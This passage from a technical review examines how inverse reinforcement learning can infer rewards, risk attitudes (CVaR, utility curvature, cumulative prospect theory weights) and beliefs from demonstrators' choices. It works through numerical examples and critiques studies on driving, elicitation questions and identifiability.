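Ten of the 15 participants chose different actions at the same level and in the same round depending on how much money they had collected. A model in which the policy depends only on the level and the round can't reproduce this. But it is very weak evidence for expected utility in particular, because someone who minimises the static CVaR of their costs also takes past costs into account, as does someone who plays safe once they have reached a target. The count includes every change of action, whether people became bolder or more cautious as they collected more. Careless answers could also produce such changes.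 The participants were few, knew enough to understand an MDP and were answering hypothetical questions.

Lazzati and Metelli then compared several utility functions by their relative misfit, the share of the highest achievable expected utility that a participant gave up. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the relative misfit of someone who accepts 28% less money in a risk-free task.

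| Utility function | Average over participants | Riskless loss of 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% | 28% |
| Square root | 13% | 15% |
| Square | 45% | 48% |
| Each participant's own, from one-off gambles | 22% | – |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the square root describes the participants better than risk neutrality does. However, the relative misfit is biased towards utility functions that flatten out, because they make any loss of money look smaller. The riskless comparison gives almost the same pattern, so most of the improvement from 28% to 13% could come from how misfit is measured.

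Lazzati and Metelli also built a utility function for each participant from their answers to eight standard gambles. If people apply one stable utility function to money, this function should predict how they play the game. Yet the square root had a smaller misfit for 12 of the 15 participants, although the measure may again explain part of the difference. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't carry their attitude to one-off gambles over to five rounds of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. If people's utilities change with the format of the task, a utility function learned in one environment may not be useful in another.

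For two participants, all four utility functions had misfits of at most 1%, so their answers are consistent with risk aversion, risk neutrality and risk seeking.

### Utility applied period by period

An automated investment adviser could infer a client's preferences from past decisions. To model this, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, consider a client who continually decides how much to spend and what share of their wealth to hold in a stock instead of a bond. The client maximises

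E[ ∫ β_t·U₁(c_t) dt + β_T·U₂(X_T) ]

U₁ gives the utility of spending c_t at time t, and U₂ gives the utility of the wealth X_T that remains at the final date T. The weight β_t measures how much time t matters to the client. It doesn't have to decline steadily, so it can represent a client who cares especially about the years when their children are at college. The learner is given a model of how the stock and the bond behave, but not the utility functions or the weights.

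Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment can be enough to identify all of these, up to shifting and stretching. The learner must know the client's complete policy, and several technical conditions must hold, such as the client's stock holdings never reaching their upper limit. Lazzati and Metelli's negative results don't contradict this, because their examples offer only two or three actions. The client picks from a continuous range, so the exact share in stock shows the point at which slightly more risk would no longer be worthwhile. Observing this share at every level of wealth provides the same kind of information as a long series of standard gambles.

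The calculation is short for a client who spends nothing before the final date, weights all times equally and has the utility function U₂(x) = x^θ/θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The best share in stock is

share = (μ − r) / (σ²·(1 − θ))

where μ − r is the stock's average return above that of the bond and σ² is the variance of the stock's return. If these are 0.02 and 0.04, a client who keeps 80% in stock has θ = 1 − 0.02/(0.8 × 0.04) = 0.375. A client with a square-root utility would hold 100%. This special case applies utility to final wealth, just as Lazzati and Metelli apply it to the return.

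To infer preferences from data, Cao and colleagues switch to an MDP in which the demonstrator applies the utility function to each reward separately and adds up the discounted results. Earlier rewards then don't affect later choices, so a demonstrator with square-root utility takes the sure €50 even after collecting €1,000. Since the utility of a reward is itself a reward function, the inference problem is standard IRL with a restricted family of rewards and an unknown discount factor.

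The learner fits the utility parameters and the discount factor together by maximising the likelihood of the observed actions under a Boltzmann policy. Cao and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave near the true parameters. A search should therefore find them if it starts close enough, but may not if it starts far away.

### Imitating risk-taking without a utility function

A learner that only has to imitate someone doesn't need their utility function. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) aim to reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns when the reward is known. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which lines up the outcomes of two distributions from worst to best and averages the gaps.

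A policy based only on the state, the step and the running total can provably match the demonstrator's distribution of total reward exactly, whatever else the demonstrator's choices depend on. It takes each action as often as the demonstrator does in the same state, at the same step and with the same total. Rounding the rewards to multiples of θ adds an error of at most H·θ. In one three-step example, every policy that ignores past reward is off by at least 0.5.

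This approach also works for demonstrators who don't maximise expected utility. If the learner's and demonstrator's distributions of total reward match to within ε, their CVaRs at level α match to within ε/α. But the learned policy can't be used to predict what the demonstrator would do in an environment with different odds. When the reward is unknown, Lazzati and Metelli require the distributions to match under every possible reward function, so the learner still doesn't find out what the demonstrator wants.

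Wu and colleagues do infer the reward, with a criterion that doesn't depend on a particular utility function. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns dominate those of the learner's policy, meaning that the demonstrator's returns are at least as likely to exceed any given amount. Anyone with an increasing utility function would then like the demonstrator's returns at least as much as the learner's. But a risk-averse demonstrator's returns may not dominate the alternatives under the true reward. A sure 50 doesn't dominate the coin flip, because only the flip can pay more than 50.

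But Wu and colleagues still have to assume the demonstrator's risk attitude. In their paper on utility learning, Lazzati and Metelli leave jointly inferring the reward and the utility function to future work.

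## How are distorted probability weights learned?

A utility function changes what each total is worth to the demonstrator but not the probabilities, so it cannot reproduce Allais's choices. Rank-dependent models can, because an outcome's weight in them depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. The learner must then find a function of probabilities, usually from a short list of candidates or a family with one or two parameters.

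### Weights that depend on rank

Order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The demonstrator is sure to get at least x₁, so its utility counts in full. Each improvement on it counts only in part, according to a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

V = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed over i = 2 to n

The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

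Suppose that utility is linear, r(p) = p², and the outcomes 0, 50 and 100 are equally likely. The chance of getting at least 50 is 2/3 and the chance of getting 100 is 1/3, so

V = 0 + (2/3)² · 50 + (1/3)² · 50 = 27.8

The mean is 50. Collecting the terms for each outcome gives weights of 5/9 for 0, 3/9 for 50 and 1/9 for 100, although all three outcomes are equally likely.

Rank-dependent weights always sum to 1, so a gamble is never valued below its worst outcome. Applying r to each outcome's own probability would be simpler, but the three weights would then be 1/9 each and sum to 1/3. A gamble between 100, 101 and 102 would be worth 33.7.

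With r(p) = p³ and linear utility, the formula reproduces Allais's pattern. In millions, the sure payment is worth 1 and the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth 0.99³ + 4 · 0.1³ = 0.974, so the demonstrator takes the sure payment. In the other pair, a 10% chance of five million is worth 5 · 0.1³ = 0.005 and an 11% chance of one million is worth 0.11³ = 0.0013, so the demonstrator takes the chance of five million. The pattern arises because cubing makes the loss of one percentage point matter far more at certainty than at 11%.

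Some choices can be explained equally well by distorted probability weights or by a curved utility function. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise. A demonstrator with r(p) = p² and linear utility has a certainty equivalent of p²x, and so does an expected-utility demonstrator with a square-root utility. Both value the coin flip for 150 at 37.5, and they would agree for any other prize or probability. They differ on the gamble with three outcomes, which the square-root demonstrator values at 32.4 and the other at 27.8.

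### Spectral risk measures and cumulative prospect theory

Economists call this model rank-dependent utility. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak calls the same formula risk-weighted expected utility and defends it as an account of how rational people may choose.

A spectral risk measure is the special case with linear utility and an r whose slope never decreases as p grows. Worse outcomes then count at least as much as better ones, relative to their probabilities. Both r(p) = p² and the function for CVaR at level 0.7 meet this condition on the slope. The CVaR function is zero up to p = 0.3 and then rises in a straight line to 1. At p = 0.5 it equals 0.286, the weight of winning in the coin flip. Cheng and colleagues define spectral measures as weighted averages of CVaRs. For r(p) = p², the average runs over all levels α from 0 to 1, with weight 2α.

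Spectral measures are coherent, and r determines the risk envelope for any stated probabilities.

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, extends the formula in a different direction. It applies a prospect value function v to outcomes relative to a reference point, and it has separate weighting functions for gains and losses:

weight of a gain x = w⁺(P(X ≥ x)) − w⁺(P(X > x))

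weight of a loss x = w⁻(P(X ≤ x)) − w⁻(P(X < x))

In cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the weight on a gain depends on the chance of doing at least that well, and the weight on a loss depends on the chance of doing at least that badly. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) note in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* that CPT reduces to rank-dependent utility when the weighting functions for gains (w⁺) and losses (w⁻) satisfy w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p).

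The usual weighting function has one parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman used laboratory gambles to estimate γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A demonstrator with γ = 0.61 gives a 1% chance of the best outcome a weight of 5.5% and a 90% chance a weight of 71%. No spectral measure can represent this demonstrator, because a spectral measure never gives the best outcome more weight than its probability.

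Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, give an example with two bets. The safe bet has a 95% chance of paying €20. The risky bet has a 51% chance of paying €50 and a 44% chance of losing €5, and otherwise pays nothing. The risky bet has the higher mean, 23.3 against 19. But with the laboratory values (exponents of 0.88, and losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains), the 95% chance has a weight of 0.79 and the 51% chance only 0.43. The safe bet is then worth 11.1 and the risky bet 9.4. Brihaye and colleagues give 10.2 for the risky bet, which is still less than the safe bet's 11.1.

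### Questions that separate two candidates

Cheng and colleagues' learner chooses the transition probabilities and works from a finite list of candidates that must include the true one. In the one-period version, each candidate is a cost function paired with a spectral risk measure, and the demonstrator picks a single action.

Suppose the candidates are CVaR at level 0.7 and CVaR at level 0.5, with the same cost function. The learner can offer a choice between a 70% chance of losing 50 and a 30% chance of losing 100:

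| Candidate | 70% chance of losing 50 | 30% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level 0.7 | 50 | 42.9 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 50 | 60 |

The candidates predict different choices on the question, so the demonstrator's answer is evidence for one of them. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different candidates, even when both the costs and the risk measures differ. Their proof requires at least three states with different costs. With only two possible costs, every demonstrator would choose the action with the smaller chance of the higher cost, so no one could infer the risk measure from the answers.

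They also scale all costs to run from 0 to 1, which makes no difference to a coherent demonstrator, and exclude risk measures that put unlimited weight on the worst cases.

### From answers to probabilities

The learner scores each candidate by its regret, meaning how much worse the chosen action is than the best action by that candidate's own assessment. After N questions, candidate ℓ has a probability proportional to

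exp(−k · (regret₁ + regret₂ + ⋯ + regret_N))

where k sets how fast the learner updates. If the demonstrator accepts the 30% chance of losing 100, the candidate with level 0.7 has no regret. The other has a regret of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. With k = 4, two equally likely candidates move to 60% and 40%. Ten such answers would bring the first to 98%. With a very large k, a single answer practically removes a candidate from the list.

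The true candidate never accumulates regret, because the demonstrator always chooses optimally. Every other candidate accumulates regret whenever a question separates it from the true one, and a question that separates them still does so after a small change. Randomly chosen questions therefore keep adding regret to every other candidate, so the learner eventually identifies the true one. This guarantee includes no bound on the number of questions needed.

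To learn faster, Cheng and colleagues score each question by multiplying two regrets, where each regret is what one candidate would lose by making the other's choice. The question in the table scores 0.071 × 0.1 = 0.0071. One rule picks the question that scores highest for the two most probable candidates. Another picks the question with the highest average score over pairs of candidates drawn according to their current probabilities, which can help when the true candidate is not yet among the top two.

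### Thirty-six candidates

In the one-period experiments, each environment had three states and two actions, and the learner could choose from 500 environments in each of 25 runs. The simulated demonstrator weighted the mean cost by 0.25 and CVaR at level 0.7 by 0.75. The list had 36 candidates, which combined three cost functions, four CVaR levels and three ways of weighting CVaR against the mean. All methods identified the correct candidate, but choosing environments at random took up to 5,000 rounds. Both design rules were much faster, and the one that compares the top two candidates was slightly faster than the other.

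The three cost functions contained the same numbers, 0, 0.5 and 1, in different orders. The learner therefore had to identify which state was worst, but not how much worse it was. Inferring the relative sizes of costs would be harder, since a high cost can be mistaken for strong risk aversion.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a demonstrator who was not among the candidates, with a CVaR level halfway between two neighbouring ones. Questions chosen by the design rules eventually identified a close candidate, while random questions did not identify any.

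No client of an automated investment adviser will answer hundreds of questions. With a larger k, the method reaches a confident answer sooner but may favour the wrong candidate. If the cost function is known, a single question with as many options as there are candidates can in principle identify the risk measure. For 12 risk measures, Cheng and colleagues' construction needs 12 options and 25 different levels of cost, which is more than most people could compare reliably.

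In the multi-period version, the learner must also identify the discount factor, and it sums the regrets over the states. Cheng and colleagues again prove that separating environments exist, even for two candidates that differ only in their discount factors. The experiment again had 36 candidates, this time combining two cost functions, three CVaR levels, two weightings and three discount factors. Learning was slower than in the one-period case. The two design rules were about equally fast, but the one that averages over pairs gave more consistent results.

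### Allowing for mistaken answers

The guarantee fails if a demonstrator sometimes answers against their own preferences, because the true candidate then accumulates regret too. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) addresses this for known payoffs. Its candidates include non-spectral ones, such as the range between two quantiles.

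In the experiments, the learner multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.55 if the candidate predicted the demonstrator's answer and by 0.45 if it did not, then rescales the probabilities. If the demonstrator picks their preferred option only 60% of the time, the log odds of the true candidate against a rival rise by 0.04 on average with each question on which the two disagree, so 100 such questions typically lead to odds of about 55 to 1. This fits the simulations, in which the learner identified the right candidate out of 19 after about 100 questions at this level of noise.

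Liu and colleagues also prove that the remaining doubt shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. But the proof relies on the questions that the learner aims at a random pair of candidates, and these made up 1% of the questions in the experiments. With those settings and answers that are consistent 60% of the time, the bound only becomes informative after more than a trillion questions, so the evidence for fast learning comes from the simulations.

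When the list did not include the true measure, the learner again settled on a similar one. For a demonstrator who considers the worst 5% of cases, it chose the measure that considers the worst 10%, and its probability for that measure approached 1. A high probability therefore does not show that the list contains the true measure.

Zhang and colleagues aim to learn the full CPT model, again by asking questions about gambles. They approximate the value function and both weighting functions with straight segments. A choice between two gambles then gives an inequality that contains products of unknown values and unknown weights, similar to the products of probabilities and cost weights in Singh and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues avoid these products by asking four special types of question. They learn the weights for gains and losses separately, then use them to design questions about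 the whole value function. They test the method with simulated answers.

### Why distorted weights are hard to plan with

A learner that works from ordinary demonstrations must predict whole policies, and distorted probability weights make this much harder than a prospect value function does. Lepel and Barakat (2024) explain in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* that planning backwards with a running total works for utility functions but fails once the demonstrator also distorts probabilities.

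Suppose a fair coin pays 200 on heads, and tails leads to a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 150 or nothing. Take a demonstrator with r(p) = p² and linear utility. Before the coin is flipped, planning to gamble after tails is worth 0.75² · 150 + 0.5² · 50 = 96.9, and planning to take the sure 50 is worth 50 + 0.5² · 150 = 87.5. If heads paid nothing, the sure 50 would be the better plan, at 12.5 against 9.4. The best action after tails therefore depends on what heads would have paid, even though the running total after tails is zero in both cases. Working backwards from tails alone gives the sure 50, because the gamble is worth only 37.5 at that point.

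The best policy may also be random, even with linear utility. With γ = 0.61, a 50% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 320 are each worth 42.1 to the demonstrator. Tossing a coin to choose between the two gives a 25% chance of 100 and a 2.5% chance of 320, which together are worth 50.6. Mixing helps because this weighting function overweights small probabilities. An observer could easily mistake this deliberate mixing for Boltzmann noise.

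The planner can still limit the search to policies based on the state, the time and the running total, but finding the best one is difficult. Lepel and Barakat's algorithm improves a policy step by step and is only guaranteed to reach a point where small changes no longer help. Brihaye and colleagues' algorithm can approximate the best CPT value to any precision, but its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Evaluating a fixed policy takes only polynomial time, but an IRL learner has to search for the best policy again for every parameter setting it tries.

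Applying CPT separately at each step restores the backward recursion but, as with CVaR, describes a different demonstrator. A demonstrator who distorts each of two successive 10% chances gives the pair a weight of 0.186² = 3.5%, while one who distorts the combined 1% chance gives it a weight of 5.5%.

### Weights estimated from drivers

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, avoid the planning problem by modelling a single decision: whether a driver merges into a roundabout ahead of another car or waits. They fit the model to 67 recorded encounters in three steps:

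1. Standard IRL learns a utility function for speed, acceleration, jerk and distance from driving in which no such decision is at stake.
2. A fixed formula gives the probability that the other car will yield, based on how much sooner one car would reach the crossing point.
3. Logistic regression finds the exponent α of the value function and the parameter γ of the weighting function.

The estimates are α = 0.983, which makes the value function almost linear, and γ = 0.674, which makes a 10% chance count as 17% and a 90% chance as 76%. Sun and colleagues see this as the same pattern found in economic experiments. The model sets the reference point to zero and treats all utilities as gains, so it does not estimate loss aversion.

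However, the estimate of γ depends on the formula for the probability of yielding. The formula gives a 90% chance of yielding when the merging car would arrive 2.2 seconds earlier. Drivers who believe the chance is 76% and weigh it correctly will make the same choice as drivers who believe it is 90% but weigh it as 76%. Distorted weights and a formula that overstates how predictable other drivers are would therefore fit the data equally well. The printed equation also attaches the weight for yielding to the case in which the other car does not yield. If this is more than a misprint, the estimate of γ does not mean what it appears to mean.

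The model predicted 95.5% of the test decisions correctly, compared with 81.8% for a rule based only on arrival times. These percentages correspond to 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the difference may be only three decisions. A neural network reached 97% when the training and test data could include moments from the same encounter, but only 65% when they could not. Sun and colleagues did not test the same model with undistorted probabilities, so the results do not show whether the distortion improved the predictions.

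*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, using simulated players who try to leave a room without colliding. Each player is uncertain about the other's next move and applies CPT at every step. To make the recursion converge, Tian and colleagues require every reward to be at least 1, which keeps rewards away from the steep part of the value function near zero. Even a collision gives a reward of 1, so the model again contains no losses.

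From 100 simulated games, the learner estimated γ, 25 reward values for each player, and the number of steps in each player's reasoning about the other. The estimated rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral method. But the risk-neutral method also ignored the players' limited reasoning and treated the other player's path as known in advance, so we can't attribute the whole difference to probability weighting.

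Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, learn reward weights and CPT parameters together from simulated comparisons of robot behaviour. Of these three studies, only the one on roundabouts estimates a weighting parameter from real people's behaviour:

| Study | Source of the choices | Parameters learned | Parameters set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
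| Sun and colleagues | Real drivers | α and γ | Reference point |
| Tian and colleagues | Simulated players with γ = 0.5 | γ | α = 0.7, reference point |
| Tung and colleagues | Simulated users, some with laboratory values | CPT parameters | The simulated users' own parameters |

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, still describes CPT models as hard to calibrate from driving data and limited to single decisions.

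Tung and colleagues take γ = 0.61 from Tversky and Kahneman's laboratory estimates but use it in a different weighting formula, exp(−(−ln p)^γ). This gives a 1% chance a weight of 7.9% instead of the 5.5% given by the original formula, so their simulated users exaggerate rare gains more than the laboratory estimates imply.

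## Can reward and risk attitude be recovered together?

A road costs 4 to drive, and with probability p the driver also suffers damage that costs K. Suppose the driver minimises CVaR at level α. If p is at most α, the worst fraction α of cases includes all the damage, so the driver assesses the road at

4 + pK/α

If p is above α, all of the worst cases involve damage, so the assessed cost is 4 + K. The table gives the assessed costs for a cautious driver who minds damage moderately and a risk-neutral driver who minds it four times as much.

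| Chance of damage | Cautious driver (K = 40, α = 0.25) | Risk-neutral driver (K = 160, α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 84 |
| 1 | 44 | 164 |

On roads with p up to 0.25, the choice depends on K and α only through the ratio K/α, which is 160 for both drivers. A learner that sees only such roads cannot tell the drivers apart, however many trips it observes. A single choice at p = 0.5 can distinguish them. If a detour costs 60, the cautious driver takes the road and the risk-neutral driver takes the detour.

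The change in probability has to be large enough to make the two drivers choose differently. At p = 0.3 the assessed costs are 44 and 52, so both still prefer the road to the detour. Even the choice at p = 0.5 leaves some doubt, because a driver with K = 80 and α = 0.5 would also take the detour, and would make the same choice as the risk-neutral driver on every road with p up to 0.5.

### Learning the reward from certain outcomes

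At p = 1 the damage is certain and α has no effect, so a learner can find K by varying the price of the detour. It can then find K/α on a road with a small chance of damage, and divide K by that value to get α.

Lazzati and Metelli's result that the utility function cannot be inferred from behaviour in deterministic environments also helps with the joint problem, because the reward can be inferred from that behaviour without knowing the risk attitude. The same holds for coherent risk measures, under which the value of a certain cost is the cost itself. Majumdar and colleagues use this in their driving game when they estimate the cost from reactions to manoeuvres that have already happened. Sun and colleagues similarly learn their utility weights from driving in which nobody has to decide whether to merge. Both have to assume that people want the same things in calm and risky situations.

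If the demonstrator has a utility function over total reward, the learner needs to see choices between single payments and instalments to separate reward from risk attitude. A single choice between guaranteed amounts shows only that the demonstrator prefers more money to less. Someone whose reward for each payment is its square root would prefer two equal instalments to a single payment of the same total, but someone who is always indifferent between the two has reward proportional to money. If that person still takes a sure 50 over a coin flip for 150, the caution must come from the utility function.

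### Reward ambiguity under a known choice rule

Real demonstrations rarely separate certain from uncertain outcomes so neatly, and potential shaping leaves the reward in an MDP ambiguous even when the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this ambiguity for demonstrators who follow the maximum causal entropy model. They prove that for any numbers v(s), one for each state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s):

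r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy contains only 20 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The remaining 10 degrees of freedom are the state values, which the learner can choose freely.

Suppose a driver takes the main road half the time and a shortcut the other half. The shortcut has a 10% chance of ending in a traffic jam, γ is 0.9 and λ is 1. The driver may not mind the jam and may like both roads equally. Or the jam may be worth 10 less to them than arriving, and the shortcut may have an immediate advantage of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 that makes up for it.

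If the chance of a jam rises to 30%, a driver who doesn't mind jams will still split their trips evenly. A driver who does mind them now values the shortcut at 1.8 less than the main road, so they take the main road 86% of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two environments are enough in general to determine the reward up to a constant, provided their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Two different discount factors can also be enough. A known deadline can be enough too, because the policy changes as time runs out, but only if the reward stays the same over time and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

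When the environments are similar, a small error in the estimated choice probabilities can change the inferred reward a lot. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the log odds of choosing one road over the other changes the inferred penalty for a jam by 0.6 if the chance of a jam is 10% in one environment and 30% in the other. If the chances are 10% and 11%, the same error changes it by 11.

The result also depends on knowing the risk attitude. A driver might apply CVaR at level 0.5 to what happens next and consider the jam only 5 worse than arriving. CVaR doubles the weight of the jam when its chance is at most 50%, so this driver also splits their trips evenly when the chance is 10% and takes the main road 86% of the time when it is 30%. A learner that assumes the driver is risk-neutral would infer with great confidence that the jam is 10 worse than arriving. Only choices made when the chance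 of a jam is above 50% would reveal the mistake.

### Caution or pessimism?

If a road has a 10% chance of damage and a driver assesses it at 4 + 0.2K, the driver may know the odds and use CVaR at level 0.5, or may be risk-neutral and believe the chance is 20%.

The risk envelope does not separate these explanations. Singh and colleagues start from the true probabilities, multiply them by a distortion, and treat the product as the unknown. They see an advantage in having one set cover both aversion to risk and doubt about the odds, and it is an advantage for predicting the next trip under the same conditions. But if someone tells both drivers the true odds, the pessimist should start using the road more, while the cautious driver has no reason to change.

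A bet on the damage can also distinguish the pessimist from the cautious driver. The pessimist would pay up to 20 for a ticket that pays 100 if damage occurs. The cautious driver, judging the ticket on its own, would pay nothing, because the ticket is worthless in the worst half of cases. The pessimist's envelope contains only the probability 0.2, while the cautious driver's runs from 0 to 0.2. Ordinary driving seldom includes such a bet, so the lower end of the envelope usually goes unobserved.

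When a demonstrator appears to seek risk, a coherent risk measure can't separate that attitude from a mistaken belief about probabilities. The measure is at least as high as the expected cost under every distribution in its envelope, so a demonstrator whose envelope contains the true probabilities can't be risk-seeking. The model can represent apparent risk-seeking only with an envelope that excludes them. Chen and colleagues report such a case from a driving simulator, where one participant kept up a high speed for about four seconds while rapidly closing in on the car ahead. They infer that the participant thought braking unlikely, and call the participant risk-seeking. The same behaviour could come from a mistaken belief about the other car, indifference to a simulated crash, or slow reactions.

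Economists face the same problem when they infer beliefs along with rewards. Rawat and Rust give an example with 10 states and 3 actions, where the rewards, believed transition probabilities and discount factor amount to 321 parameters, but the policy provides only 20 independent numbers. Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Under that assumption, the learner would have to interpret the pessimist as either risk-averse or minding damage twice as much.

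The alternative is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. As an example, Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects the server's chance of winning the game. The study could assume a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. This also avoids the confusion with risk attitude, because when there are only two possible results, a player who cares about the game as a whole wants the highest chance of winning, whether they are cautious or bold.

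### What noise hides

So far, a single well-chosen trip could separate the cautious driver from the risk-neutral one, but the learner needs more trips if the drivers make Boltzmann choices. With β = 0.02, p = 0.5 and a detour that costs 60, the cautious driver takes the road on 58% of trips and the risk-neutral driver on 38%. A learner that starts with even odds between them needs about 38 trips, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

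The learner can reduce this number by giving the drivers a more informative choice. At p = 1, the two drivers assess the road's cost as 44 and 164. If the detour costs 104, they take the road on 77% and 23% of trips respectively, and about five trips are enough. More trips at p = 0.25 would still not help, because both drivers take the road equally often there.

This calculation assumes that β is known. If it isn't, the learner can estimate it from choices between options with known costs. But if all costs are unknown, choices can't determine β, because doubling the costs and halving β leaves every choice probability the same.

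### The argument that behaviour is never enough

The road example has a solution because both drivers use CVaR, with the same level on every road. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without such assumptions. They divide a demonstrator into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Risk attitude is then usually part of the planner.

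They prove that every reward fits every policy, because some planner always connects the two. Suppose we have seen the risk-neutral driver on every possible road. The following pairs all reproduce this driver's behaviour perfectly:

- damage costs 160, and the driver minimises expected cost
- the driver wants nothing, and would drive like this whatever the reward was
- the driver gets a reward for each action that they in fact take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward
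- the driver wants damage and long trips, and always does what serves these goals worst

Observing the demonstrator in more environments solves the problem in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's setting, but it doesn't help when the planner is arbitrary, because the planner can behave differently in each environment. A machine built to serve the demonstrator could therefore incur at least half the largest possible loss.

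Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short addition to any such program applies the planner to the reward and produces the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into an empty explanation, such as the driver who wants nothing, so no explanation can be much simpler than the empty ones. The explanation with reversed goals is also about as simple as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs.

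The argument depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. The further claim that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the empty ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and one of their examples is about risk. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's gambles in 1974, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

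This matters for anyone who acts on an inferred risk attitude. If the cautious driver's caution is part of what they want, a navigation system should respect it. If it is a mistake, the system should minimise their expected cost, which will sometimes mean sending them down a road they would have avoided. Everything the driver does is consistent with both readings. Lazzati and Metelli treat caution as rational, while *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) lists risk aversion among the systematic biases that a learner should correct for.

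### Learning the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people want or how sensibly they pursue it, and that these cannot come from observation alone. Shah and colleagues test how much a learner can infer with few such assumptions. They assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, and also that either the learner knows the reward in some tasks or the demonstrator is close to optimal.

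The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner trains the network on those tasks and then searches for the rewards that explain behaviour in the others. If no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal demonstrators, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

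The tests used grids of 14 by 14 squares, 8,000 observed policies and 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. None of the demonstrators had a risk measure, but four had distorted beliefs that affect behavior in a similar way. These were an overconfident and an underconfident demonstrator, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The overconfident demonstrator overestimates the chance of the most likely next state and takes risky routes, while the underconfident one underestimates it and makes wide detours. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward an optimal planner would collect using the inferred reward. The fixed model is an exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator.

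| Demonstrator | Fixed model | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, assumed near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98% | 87% | 89% |
| Overconfident | 98% | 82% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 99% | 87% | 89% |
| Optimal with Boltzmann noise | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Overconfident with noise | 9% | 79% | 86% |
| Underconfident with noise | 92% | 91% | 92% |

For demonstrators without noise, the fixed model did better than the learned planners even when it was wrong about the demonstrators' beliefs. The neural network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than the wrong assumption did. Shah and colleagues suggest that a wrong model can do so well here because a learner that assumes optimality can still identify the best square if the demonstrator eventually reaches it. The measure is therefore weak evidence of whether the learner has inferred how bad the dangerous squares are, which is what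 separates K from α on the road.

Noise hurt the fixed model much more than distorted beliefs did. When all methods used the same kind of network, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The learned planners averaged 90% and 86% across all 12 demonstrators, compared with 80% when the learner assumed Boltzmann choices and 67% when it assumed optimal ones.

Shah and colleagues also trained the network and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan well. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted actions on new maps with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that was taught to plan first. But its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the possible reward. This is the failure that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it shows that a model can predict actions well and still infer the wrong reward.

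Another reply is that a known bias can make the reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational demonstrator moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the learner can't infer those rewards from the move. An optimistic demonstrator heads for the larger reward despite the risk. Caution can also help. If a road has a 1% chance of damage and the detour costs 12, a risk-neutral driver takes the road for any K below 800. A driver known to use CVaR at level 0.05 takes the detour once K exceeds 40, so the learner can tell a K of 20 from a K of 100. This advantage disappears if the learner has to guess the CVaR level.

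### Choosing what the demonstrator faces

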